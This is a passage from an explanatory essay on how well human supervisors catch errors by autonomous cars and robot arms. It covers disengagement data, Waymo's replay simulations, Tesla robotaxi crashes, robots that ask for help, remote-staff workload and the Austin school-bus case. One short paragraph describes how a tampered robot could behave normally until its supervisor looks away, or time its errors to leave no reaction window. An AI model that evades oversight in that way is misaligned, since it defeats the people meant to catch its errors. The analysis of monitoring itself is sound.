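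A very large drop in the intervention rate is much stronger evidence that the cars have improved than a halving is. In the data that Hong and colleagues used, Zoox had 58 disengagements in 97,780 miles over the two years to November 2019, or one every 1,686 miles. By 2025 the distance between disengagements was 36 times as long. If the cars had not improved and Zoox had kept its criteria, its drivers would have had to not intervene in 35 out of every 36 situations where they previously did. If many of those situations were dangerous, that should have caused a lot of crashes. The cars have therefore almost certainly improved, although Apple's reports show that criteria can change too.

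Claims Journal (2020) noted that several of the companies filing disengagement reports questioned the value of the data. In 2026 the California DMV agreed, writing in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The DMV describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, but the rule itself mentions only technical failures and takeovers that safety required. Given this inconsistency, it isn't surprising that companies also disagreed about what counted as a disengagement.

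California's new rules took effect on 28 April 2026. Monthly reports began on 26 August, according to the state DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). Companies now must report a takeover only if the test driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that kept the system from driving reliably. This should remove many unneeded takeovers from the count. It may also remove some useful ones, because it's unclear whether working software that makes a bad decision has "malfunctioned".

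An error that the driver missed still doesn't count as a takeover, but it may now be recorded elsewhere, because companies must also report crashes and hard braking. In the version of this requirement that the DMV described in February, hard braking meant slowing by at least 3 metres per second while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for half a second or longer, on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miph per hour. This would record a car that brakes hard for an obstacle its driver never noticed, but not one that drives smoothly towards a pedestrian it hasn't detected.

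### How to estimate misses and unneeded takeovers

A developer can check whether a takeover was needed by restarting the robot's software in simulation from just before the person stepped in and seeing what it would have done. To find cases where a person should have taken over but didn't, a developer who hasn't planted test errors has to search the periods when nobody took over.

Random sampling works if errors are fairly common. Suppose an arm's recordings contain 10,000 one-minute stretches without a takeover, and a reviewer watches 200 of them and finds one harmful error. The best estimate is 50 errors, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1 to about 275. Reviewers can find more errors by looking first at stretches with hard braking, sudden forces or objects that came very close. The resulting count is only a minimum, because a smooth error may show none of these signs.

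The reviewer can estimate the supervisor's catch rate without finding every error. If the reviewer picks out 50 harmful errors without looking at who was in control, and the log shows that the supervisor stopped 30 of them in time, the estimated catch rate is 60%. The estimate will be too high if the reviewer and the supervisor tend to notice the same errors. The reviewer also has to judge which of the stopped errors would have done harm, which again requires simulation or a good guess.

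With enough operation, a developer could also compare the harm done with and without a supervisor:

catch rate = 1 − (harm per mile with a supervisor / harm per mile without one)

If supervised cars crash once every 200,000 miles and the same cars crash once every 100,000 miles alone, supervisors prevent half of the crashes. But developers tend to remove the supervisor only after the robot has improved. The unsupervised crash rate then comes from a better robot than the supervised rate, so comparing the two underestimates the share of crashes that supervisors prevent and can even give a negative number.

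### Waymo's replayed disengagements

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) lists every contact between a Waymo car and something else, even a pedestrian walking into the side of a stopped car. It combines this list with simulations of what would have happened without each takeover. The main data come from 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with a trained operator in the driver's seat. The paper also covers 65,000 miles driven without an operator between January 2019 and September 2020.

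For each disengagement, the researchers went through these steps:

1. They ran the software version that had been driving the car, giving it the recorded sensor data and the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. The simulation predicted the car's path over the next few seconds.
2. They checked whether the simulated car would at any moment have been in the same place as another road user, whose movements they took from the recording. If not, they counted no contact.
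3. If the paths did overlap, they replaced the other road user's recorded movement with the output of a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision. If the two still touched, this was a simulated contact, and they estimated its severity from the speed and angle.

The last step is needed because people respond to what the car does. Suppose the car begins to slow for a pedestrian standing on the pavement, but the operator sees that she isn't going to cross, takes over and drives on. In the simulation, the car keeps slowing. The driver behind had no reason to brake in reality, so if that car repeated its recorded motion, it would hit the simulated one. A real driver would probably have braked, and the model allows for this.

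There were 20 actual contacts, one of them without an operator in the car, and 27 contacts that happened only in simulation. The paper's headline figures are 18 actual and 29 simulated because the researchers moved two actual contacts to the simulated group, since these came after a takeover and would have been somewhat worse without it. With an operator aboard, 19 contacts happened and the operators seem to have prevented 27, or 59% of the total of 46. The 95% confidence interval is about 44% to 72%, which reflects only the small sample size.

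Whether 59% is good depends on how many of the contacts an operator could have prevented. In at least 13 of the 19 actual contacts, another vehicle drove into the back of the Waymo car, often while it was stopped or nearly stopped. An operator waiting at a red light can do little to prevent that. Without those 13, the share rises to 27 out of 33, or 82%. Seven of the supervised contacts, actual or simulated, were serious enough to set off an airbag in one of the vehicles, and operators prevented at most five of them.

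Neither percentage is quite the catch rate for the car's own errors, because in nearly all of the contacts someone else had broken a traffic rule or driven badly. In four of the simulated contacts, a car tried to pass on the right while the Waymo was slowing for a right turn with its indicator on. The operator took over each time. In the simulations without the takeover, the Waymo went ahead with the turn and the two cars collided. A careful driver would have waited, so the software was arguably at fault, along with the driver who tried to pass.

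### How far to trust the simulation

In nearly all disengagements, the paths don't overlap. For these, the method assumes that everyone else would have moved exactly as they did after the takeover, which is its weakest assumption. Suppose an operator brakes abruptly near a crossing, and a pedestrian who was about to step into the road stops. The simulated car drives past the stationary pedestrian, so the takeover looks unneeded. If the real car had driven on, the pedestrian might have stepped in front of it. The method models people's reactions only after it has found an overlap, so modeling them can remove contacts from the count but never add them, which makes the estimate of prevented contacts too low.

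Where the paths overlap, the result depends on Waymo's own models of human reactions, which give a single response to each situation. Real people vary, and a distracted driver might not brake at all. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated contacts might not have happened and that other disengagements might have ended in a collision. In one case, they departed from the usual model and assumed that a driver coming towards the Waymo on the wrong side of the road at night was too impaired or tired to react. The simulated Waymo stopped completely, and the other car hit it at 29 miles per hour.

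The conclusion holds even if the simulation has fairly large errors. If only half of the 27 simulated contacts would have happened, operators prevented 42% of contacts. If operators prevented 54, twice as many as simulated, the share was 74%. So they probably prevented a substantial share of contacts but far from all, at least counting those that were hard to avoid.

The miles driven without an operator could, in principle, provide an independent check. If actual and simulated contacts together give the rate for an unsupervised car, there should be a contact about every 133,000 miles, or 0.5 in those 65,000 miles. If operators made no difference, the expected number would be 0.2. There was one contact, which is consistent with either figure, and it was another rear-end collision that an operator would have struggled to prevent.

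Waymo's operators were also unusually well placed to do the job. The company chose people with good driving records, trained them, restricted their phone use and monitored them for drowsiness. I expect a lower share from someone who watches a robot alone all day while doing other work. Waymo doesn't rely on this method alone. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) lists it alongside scenario tests, hazard analysis and the replay of large numbers of driving logs.

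Schwall and colleagues mention in passing that simulation found no contact in more than 99.9% of disengagements. If this refers to the same 6.1 million miles, there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles. Had the operators ignored all 27 of the situations that led to simulated contacts, the intervention rate would have fallen by less than 0.1%, which is too little to notice in an annual report.

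In California, Waymo reported one disengagement every 13,219 miles for the same year, according to Claims Journal. The roads were different, but most of the gap must come from the definition, since Schwall and colleagues count every time automated driving ends, while California's rule covered only certain safety-related cases. A narrower definition excludes many unneeded takeovers from the count, but someone at the company has to decide which ones mattered.

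### Crashes with a monitor aboard

Crash reports have the opposite gap from takeover logs, since they leave out every error that the supervisor caught.

*Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017) covers all 26 crashes that companies reported between September 2014 and March 2017. In 16 of them the car was still driving itself at impact. In six the driver had taken over beforehand, and in the other four a person had been driving. The drivers in those six crashes may have taken over too late, although Favarò and colleagues attributed five of the crashes to the other vehicle's manoeuvres. Companies reported 5,326 disengagements over nearly the same period. Most of these probably didn't involve an imminent crash, so the figures don't show that drivers prevented a crash in all but six.

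The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes of cars with automated driving. Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with a human safety monitor in each car. It had reported 14 crashes up to February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune (2026) estimates that the cars had driven about 800,000 miles by mid-January, which works out at one crash every 57,000 miles.

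This is a poor record for cars with a monitor aboard, but it doesn't prove that the monitors were inattentive. Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* lists nine crashes from July to November 2025, including a collision with a cyclist, a car that hit an animal at 27 miles per hour and another that backed into something at 6 miles per hour. A monitor might have stopped the reversing car, but an animal that runs into the road may leave no time to react. Tesla had also moved the monitor from the driver's seat to the passenger seat for the service's launch, according to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ keep crashing despite ‘safety monitors’*. The same article notes that the monitors prevented "an unknown number of crashes", so nobody can calculate their catch rate.

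Tesla at first withheld the descriptions of its crashes, then published all 17 it had filed by then. Most of the crashes were not the automated system's fault, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. In July 2025, for example, an SUV crept forward and hit a Tesla waiting in front of it at a red light, according to the description reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*.

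In at least two of the crashes, the takeover itself went wrong. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes a car whose monitor asked for help in July 2025. A remote operator took control, sped up, and drove over the kerb into a metal fence. The other crash, in January 2026, also happened while a remote operator was driving. The net safety benefit of supervision is therefore the harm takeovers prevent minus the harm they cause.

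By the summer of 2026, some of Tesla's cars were driving without monitors. EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026) reports two crashes of such cars in Texas between mid-June and mid-July, both while the Tesla was standing still. This is hard to compare with the earlier period using the formula for harm with and without a supervisor, because the report gives no mileage for the cars without monitors, a month is very short, and the software had changed in the meantime.

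The federal data also have weaknesses. In its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla that numerous reports had arrived several months or more after the crash. NHTSA also warns that companies have sometimes confused fully automated systems with driver assistance, which requires the person to watch the road throughout. That mistake could put a crash in the wrong category.

### Reviewing whole robot runs

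There are no public crash reports for robot arms, but it should be easier to review everything, because a training session may last only an hour or two and the cameras record all of it. Nobody seems to have published such a review that counts how many harmful errors operators caught and how many they missed. Researchers usually label each run as a success or a failure, which hides cases where the arm knocked something over but still completed its task.

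Teegavarapu and colleagues came closest with their simulated arm, but they scored the arm's progress towards the goal rather than the damage it did. Someone could go through the same kind of recording and mark each harmful error, when it first became visible, and whether the supervisor stopped it in time. With 200 such errors, the catch rate would be accurate to within about 7 percentage points.

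Even a perfect review of this kind would cover only ordinary errors, those caused by gaps in the robot's training, faulty sensors or other people's behaviour. Someone who tampers with a robot can choose what it does wrong and when. They could make it behave normally until the supervisor looks away, or pick a movement that leaves the supervisor a fifth of a second to react. The 59% from Arizona can't be used to estimate how many errors caused by tampering a supervisor would catch.

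## Robots that ask for help, and one person for many robots

Paying someone to watch one robot all day is expensive, and research on vigilance suggests that the person is likely to miss errors. Many developers therefore have the robot call a person only when its software detects trouble, so the person can look after other robots or do other work in the meantime. These robot-gated systems have trained better policies with less human effort, but nobody stops the errors that the software doesn't detect. The person can also give the wrong answer, as happened with a driverless taxi in Austin, Texas, in January 2026.

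### Signal, threshold and hand-back rule

A robot-gated system computes a number that should rise when the robot is in trouble. If the number passes a threshold, the system asks a person to take over, and another rule determines when the robot regains control. HG-DAgger's doubt, the disagreement between its networks, could serve as this number.

SafeDAgger, from 2017, uses a second network to estimate whether the policy's next action would differ from the expert's by more than a set amount (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021, *LazyDAgger*). If so, the expert controls the robot until the estimate changes. Near the threshold, the estimate can change every few steps, so the expert has to take over often and very briefly.

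Each switch takes time, because the person has to stop what they are doing, get hold of the controls and understand the scene. Hoque and colleagues add this to the time spent driving:

supervisor's time = L · number of switches + number of human actions

L is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. Ten takeovers of two actions each involve 20 switches and take 20L + 20 units of time. Two takeovers of ten actions each include the same number of human actions but only four switches, so they take 4L + 20. If L is 15, the totals are 320 and 80.

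LazyDAgger keeps SafeDAgger's signal but changes the rule for handing control back to the robot. While the person is in control, the software compares their action with the one the policy would have chosen. The person keeps control until the difference falls below a second, lower threshold, and the gap between the two thresholds prevents constant switching. In three simulated movement tasks, with a program as the supervisor, LazyDAgger needed 60% fewer switches than SafeDAgger without performing worse.

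LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the person's commands during a takeover, so that the data cover more situations. This may help training, but it makes a rescue less precise.

### Asking within a budget

The distance between two actions doesn't show how much the difference matters. A few millimetres are harmless when a gripper moves through empty air, but not when it lowers a ring onto a peg. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore combines two signals. One is novelty, the disagreement within an ensemble of policies. The other is

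risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

where Q is the estimated chance that the policy will reach the goal after taking action a in state s, with later successes counting for less. The robot asks for help if either signal passes its threshold, so it can also ask in a familiar place where it often fails. The person hands back control once their actions are close to the robot's and the risk is below the median of its past values.

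The developer sets the thresholds indirectly, by stating how often a person has time to help. If that is 1% of the time, each threshold is the value that only 1% of the robot's earlier states exceeded. This saves a lot of tuning, but the thresholds then depend on the person's availability rather than on the danger. If the developer halves the percentage, the robot will stop reporting some problems that are just as dangerous as before.

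In simulation, a robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. The researchers tested each finished policy in 100 runs on its own and then in 20 runs with a person available.

| Method | Success alone | Success with a person available |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 24% | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 48% | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 57% | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73% | 20 of 20 |

With LazyDAgger, nine of the 20 runs failed even though someone was ready to help. Unless the help itself was poor, the robot must have asked for it too late or not at all, or taken back control too soon. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in all 20 runs, which is encouraging but still compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

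Ten people then each supervised three of these simulated robots at once. With the robot-gated methods, they played a memory card game until a robot asked for help. With HG-DAgger, they skipped the game and watched all three robots. Each session lasted 350 time steps.

| Method | Tasks completed | Takeovers | Human actions | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | 10.6 | 198 | – |
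| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 234 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 220 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 179 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, one person and three robots completed 80% more tasks than with constant watching, and the person also got something else done. SafeDAgger's poorly timed requests led to the worst result, so having robots ask for help isn't always better than watching them. The study measured only completed tasks, so it doesn't show how many of the robots' errors went unreported or how many errors people missed while watching.

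### Learning when a person would step in

In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) argue that disagreement between networks poorly predicts when a person would take over. In one of their simulated drives, the car in front suddenly turned right and the supervisor judged a takeover necessary, but the disagreement signal didn't predict the danger. In another, the signal triggered a request for help on a bend that the car could handle.

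The AIM method learns from an expert's corrections when to ask for help. The expert watches the first two runs and decides when to intervene. AIM then trains a score toward −1 for the expert's action in a given situation and toward +1 for the policy's action if it differs too much from the expert's. Training also passes high scores back to earlier steps, so the car can ask before it reaches the dangerous spot. It asks when the score is higher than for 95% of its own earlier steps.

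After 2,000 steps of expert involvement, AIM's policy completed 82% of test drives, close to the expert's 84%. ThriftyDAgger reached 58% and HG-DAgger 61%. In a simple maze, AIM reached 63% with about 400 expert steps, while ThriftyDAgger reached 42% with 2,000.

The comparison with HG-DAgger depends on how you count effort. Cai and colleagues counted every step the expert had to watch, so HG-DAgger's policy learned from only about 900 expert actions, while AIM's learned from 1,900. This is fair if watching is as tiring as driving. A bigger limitation is that all the experts were programs, which can start driving well at any moment. A person who was busy with something else first has to work out what is going on.

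### Comparing plans with past successes

AutoIntervene, a system from August 2026, hands a robot arm to its operator when the arm's plan no longer resembles past successes. Five times a second, it checks how similar the current camera images are to those from successful runs, using the worst match among the three cameras, and how far the planned movement is from the movements recorded in similar scenes.

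Tang and Zhi set the thresholds using six successful demonstrations that they kept out of training. The system rejects a plan if the images match worse, or the movement differs more, than in 95% of the comparisons from these demonstrations. After two rejections in a row, the system passes control to the operator. The thresholds for returning control are stricter, so the arm doesn't immediately ask for help again.

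On seven real tasks with a two-armed robot, average success rose from 30.9% to 80.0% after two rounds of corrections, but only to 68.6% when the operator decided when to take over and hand back. The operator also spent more time in control that way, about 180 seconds per task compared with 123. Tang and Zhi suggest that people keep hold of the controls after the problem is solved, which fills the training data with steps the policy could already do.

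*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, October 2026) automates most of the human help. It adds a learned scheduler to HIL-SERL that chooses between the policy, a controller that steers the arm back towards a demonstrated path, and a program that plans movements from the estimated positions of objects. At intervals, the scheduler lets the policy run without help for a while to test how well it performs.

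| Method | Average success on five real tasks | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

The arm still received help in 56% of the training steps, but nearly all of it was automated. In a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as it improved.

The figure of 0.8% leaves out the time people spent watching. Lin and colleagues kept human takeover as a safety override outside the scheduler, and people used it mainly early in training, when the policy could get into unsafe states. On the ring task, a person controlled the robot for 0.3% of the 131 minutes of training, or about 24 seconds. If someone had to be ready to intervene for the rest of that time, they had less work to do but still couldn't leave.

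### Errors that don't raise a request

With all of these methods, a robot that is wrong but confident doesn't ask for help. Networks trained on the same recordings can agree on the same mistake. With HG-DAgger, the simulated car still hit things in states where measured doubt was low. If a success estimate comes from runs in which every white jar contained sugar, it will be high when the arm picks up a white jar of salt. AutoIntervene would probably accept that plan too, since both the scene and the movement look like a past success.

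If nobody is watching, the catch rate is

catch rate = share of harmful errors reported in time × share of those handled correctly and in time

If a robot reports 80% of its harmful errors and the person it alerts handles 95% of those well, the catch rate is 76%. A supervisor who is watching the robot might also catch some of the errors it doesn't report, but one who is busy with another task won't.

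Researchers rarely measure how many errors a robot fails to report. Tang and Zhi did so by moving a box five centimetres, so that the arm would fail to grasp its lid. They compared their system with versions of LazyDAgger and RND-DAgger, which asks for help when a situation looks new. They ran each method ten times with the box moved and ten times undisturbed.

| Method | Requests after a staged failure | Undisturbed runs with a needless request |
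|---|---|---|
| LazyDAgger | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| RND-DAgger | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| AutoIntervene | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| AutoIntervene, movement check only | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The two older methods missed 60% and 20% of the failures. RND-DAgger asked for help in nine out of ten normal runs, so it would often ask during a failure by chance, which makes its result worse than it looks. AutoIntervene missed no failures, but ten runs are too few to rule out a miss rate of up to 26%. When it checked only the planned movement and ignored how well the images matched, it missed every failure.

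Tang and Zhi also tested a failure that was harder to detect than a moved box. They lowered the object the arm was supposed to grasp, which barely changed the camera images. AutoIntervene asked for help in all ten runs, but only after repeated failed grasps. It tracks how far the task should have progressed, and it asked once it had no recorded movements left to compare with. Without this tracking, it asked in only three of ten runs.

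In the test with the box, a request counted as successful if it came up to three seconds after the failed grasp, so these figures are not catch rates. The robot can still try again with a lid after that delay, but if the gripper had knocked over a glass, a request made afterward would have come too late to prevent it from breaking.

### How many robots one person can help

Making a robot ask more readily reduces the number of missed errors but gives its supervisor more to do. The workload per person is

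workload = robots per person × requests per hour × hours per request

Suppose one person looks after 20 robots, each robot asks for help 1.5 times an hour, and handling each request takes a minute on average. The workload is 20 × 1.5 × 1/60 = 0.5, so requests fill half of the person's time. If the developer lowers the threshold for asking and the number of requests doubles, they fill all of it.

Well before that point, robots have to wait because their requests coincide. The table uses a standard queueing model, which assumes that robots ask for help at random times, that some requests take longer than others, and that a robot stands still until it has been helped.

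| Robots per person | Workload | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 47 seconds |
| 40 | 1.0 | 4.3 minutes |
| 60 | 1.5 | 19 minutes |

With 60 robots, about a third would be standing still at any moment. If ten people share the work of looking after 200 robots, the workload per person is still 0.5, but fewer than one request in 20 has to wait.

However, requests don't always come at random times. If a power cut turns off the traffic lights, many driverless cars may ask for help at once. If ten cars ask together and one person spends a minute on each, the last car waits nine minutes.

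The study with three robots shows the same effect. With ThriftyDAgger, people were busy for 51% of the session and each robot stood idle for an average of 26 of the 350 steps. With SafeDAgger, people were busy for 67% of the time and the robots stood idle for 38 steps.

A robot can wait safely for help only if it can stop in a harmless position. In *LazyDAgger*, Hoque and colleagues assume that the task can be paused during a handover. An arm holding a jar can usually pause safely, but a cup that has already slipped will land long before anyone answers. A request for help therefore protects against an error only if the robot asks and stops in time.

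### Remote staff for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are the largest public example of machines that ask for help. In February 2026, US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies developing driverless vehicles about their remote staff. His office based its report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, on their replies.

At most of the companies, staff can answer a vehicle's questions or suggest a path but can't drive it. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that if nobody answers one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla is an exception. According to its letter, staff can drive a car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour.

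Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one person for every 43 cars, although not every car is on the road at once. According to Waymo's letter to the senator, the software contacts the staff when a situation is ambiguous, and they return to a shared pool after answering. They don't passively watch the cars, so they can catch only errors that the software contacts them about.

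The fleet has grown since then. According to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2,895 cars made up nearly three quarters of Waymo's fleet in November 2026, which implies a total of about 3,900 or slightly more. Waymo does not appear to have published a newer staffing figure, so the current ratio is unknown.

Markey's office also asked how long signals take to travel between the vehicle and the staff. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The others reported these one-way delays:

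| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 0.10–0.14 s | 0.50 s |
| Waymo, US staff | 0.15 s | – |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 0.25 s | – |
| Nuro | 0.20 s | – |
| Motional | 0.30 s from the car, 0.08 s back | – |
| Zoox | – | 0.33 s |

Delays like these would matter a great deal if staff were driving. A car at 15 metres per second travels 7.5 metres in half a second, and Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous. The delays matter much less when staff are advising a stationary car. According to Waymo's letter, the average time from a request to an answer is "a matter of seconds", and the person presumably spends most of that time looking at the scene and deciding.

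None of the seven companies disclosed how often its staff help. Waymo wrote that requests per mile have fallen and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers, but it treats the numbers as trade secrets. Motional disclosed only what its requests were about. In 2022, about 90% concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now.

The frequency of requests can't be worked out from the number of staff either. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles each hour for every person on duty. If an answer takes 30 seconds and staff are busy 60% of the time, each person answers 72 requests an hour, or one for every 4.7 miles driven. If they are busy only 6% of the time, the rate is one every 47 miles. The published figures are compatible with both rates.

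Companies have ways to keep the queue short. Waymo predicts demand by city and time of day. Zoox tracks how busy its staff are and, if necessary, calls in more people or reduces the number of available taxis. This is sensible because a company with a fixed number of staff would have a reason to make its cars ask for help less often.

### The school bus in Austin

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were extended, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what followed.

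An empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote staff the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus illegally during the stop, four of them before the agent answered. There was no collision.

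The car stopped in time and sent the agent the right question, but the agent misjudged the situation and gave the wrong answer. Markey's office raised the possibility that a slow connection had shown the agent outdated images. This seems unlikely, because the bus apparently had its stop arms out the whole time, so an image from half a second earlier would have shown them too. The agent was also in the United States, which rules out the longer delay to the Philippines.

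The reason for the agent's mistake is less clear. Passing cars may have blocked the view, or the drivers who didn't stop may have influenced the agent. The question also combined two things, so "No" could have meant that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published its account in March.

All seven companies told the senator that their vehicles can ignore dangerous advice. Waymo's letter cites a video of a car delaying a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. The car can reject this kind of advice because it can detect the cyclist itself. In Austin, passing the bus was dangerous because a child might have stepped into the road. The lane was probably clear, so a check for obstacles in the car's path would not have found anything wrong.

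The agent's answer also concerned exactly what the car was unsure about. Suppose that agents answer "no" for 2% of school buses with active signals and for 98% of other vehicles. A "no" then divides the odds that the signals are active by 49, which lowers a probability of 90% to 16%. The probability would stay above 50% only if the car's initial estimate was above 98%, and then the car would have little reason to ask.

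The car could still have waited, because even a 16% chance that children are boarding justifies waiting a few more seconds. It could also have asked a second person. If it had first put the chance that the signals were active at 50%, one "no" would have lowered that to 2%, and a second, independent "no" would have lowered it to 0.04%. The second answer would help much less if both people were looking at the same poor picture.

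The companies' claim is therefore plausible for advice about where to drive, but the Austin case shows that it doesn't hold for every answer about what the car sees. To protect against a wrong answer, the car needs either its own evidence or a rule that keeps it waiting when the evidence conflicts.

Similar incidents happened outside Austin. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update because they could pass school buses after slowing or stopping. NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. St-Pierre reports that Austin's schools recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's recorded six, and that Waymo said it had received no school bus citations since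 March.

The number of these cases in which the car had asked for help is not public. The senator's letter asked Waymo to describe every crash or near miss that remote staff had contributed to. Waymo replied five weeks after the incident in Austin but declined to answer that question, citing confidentiality.
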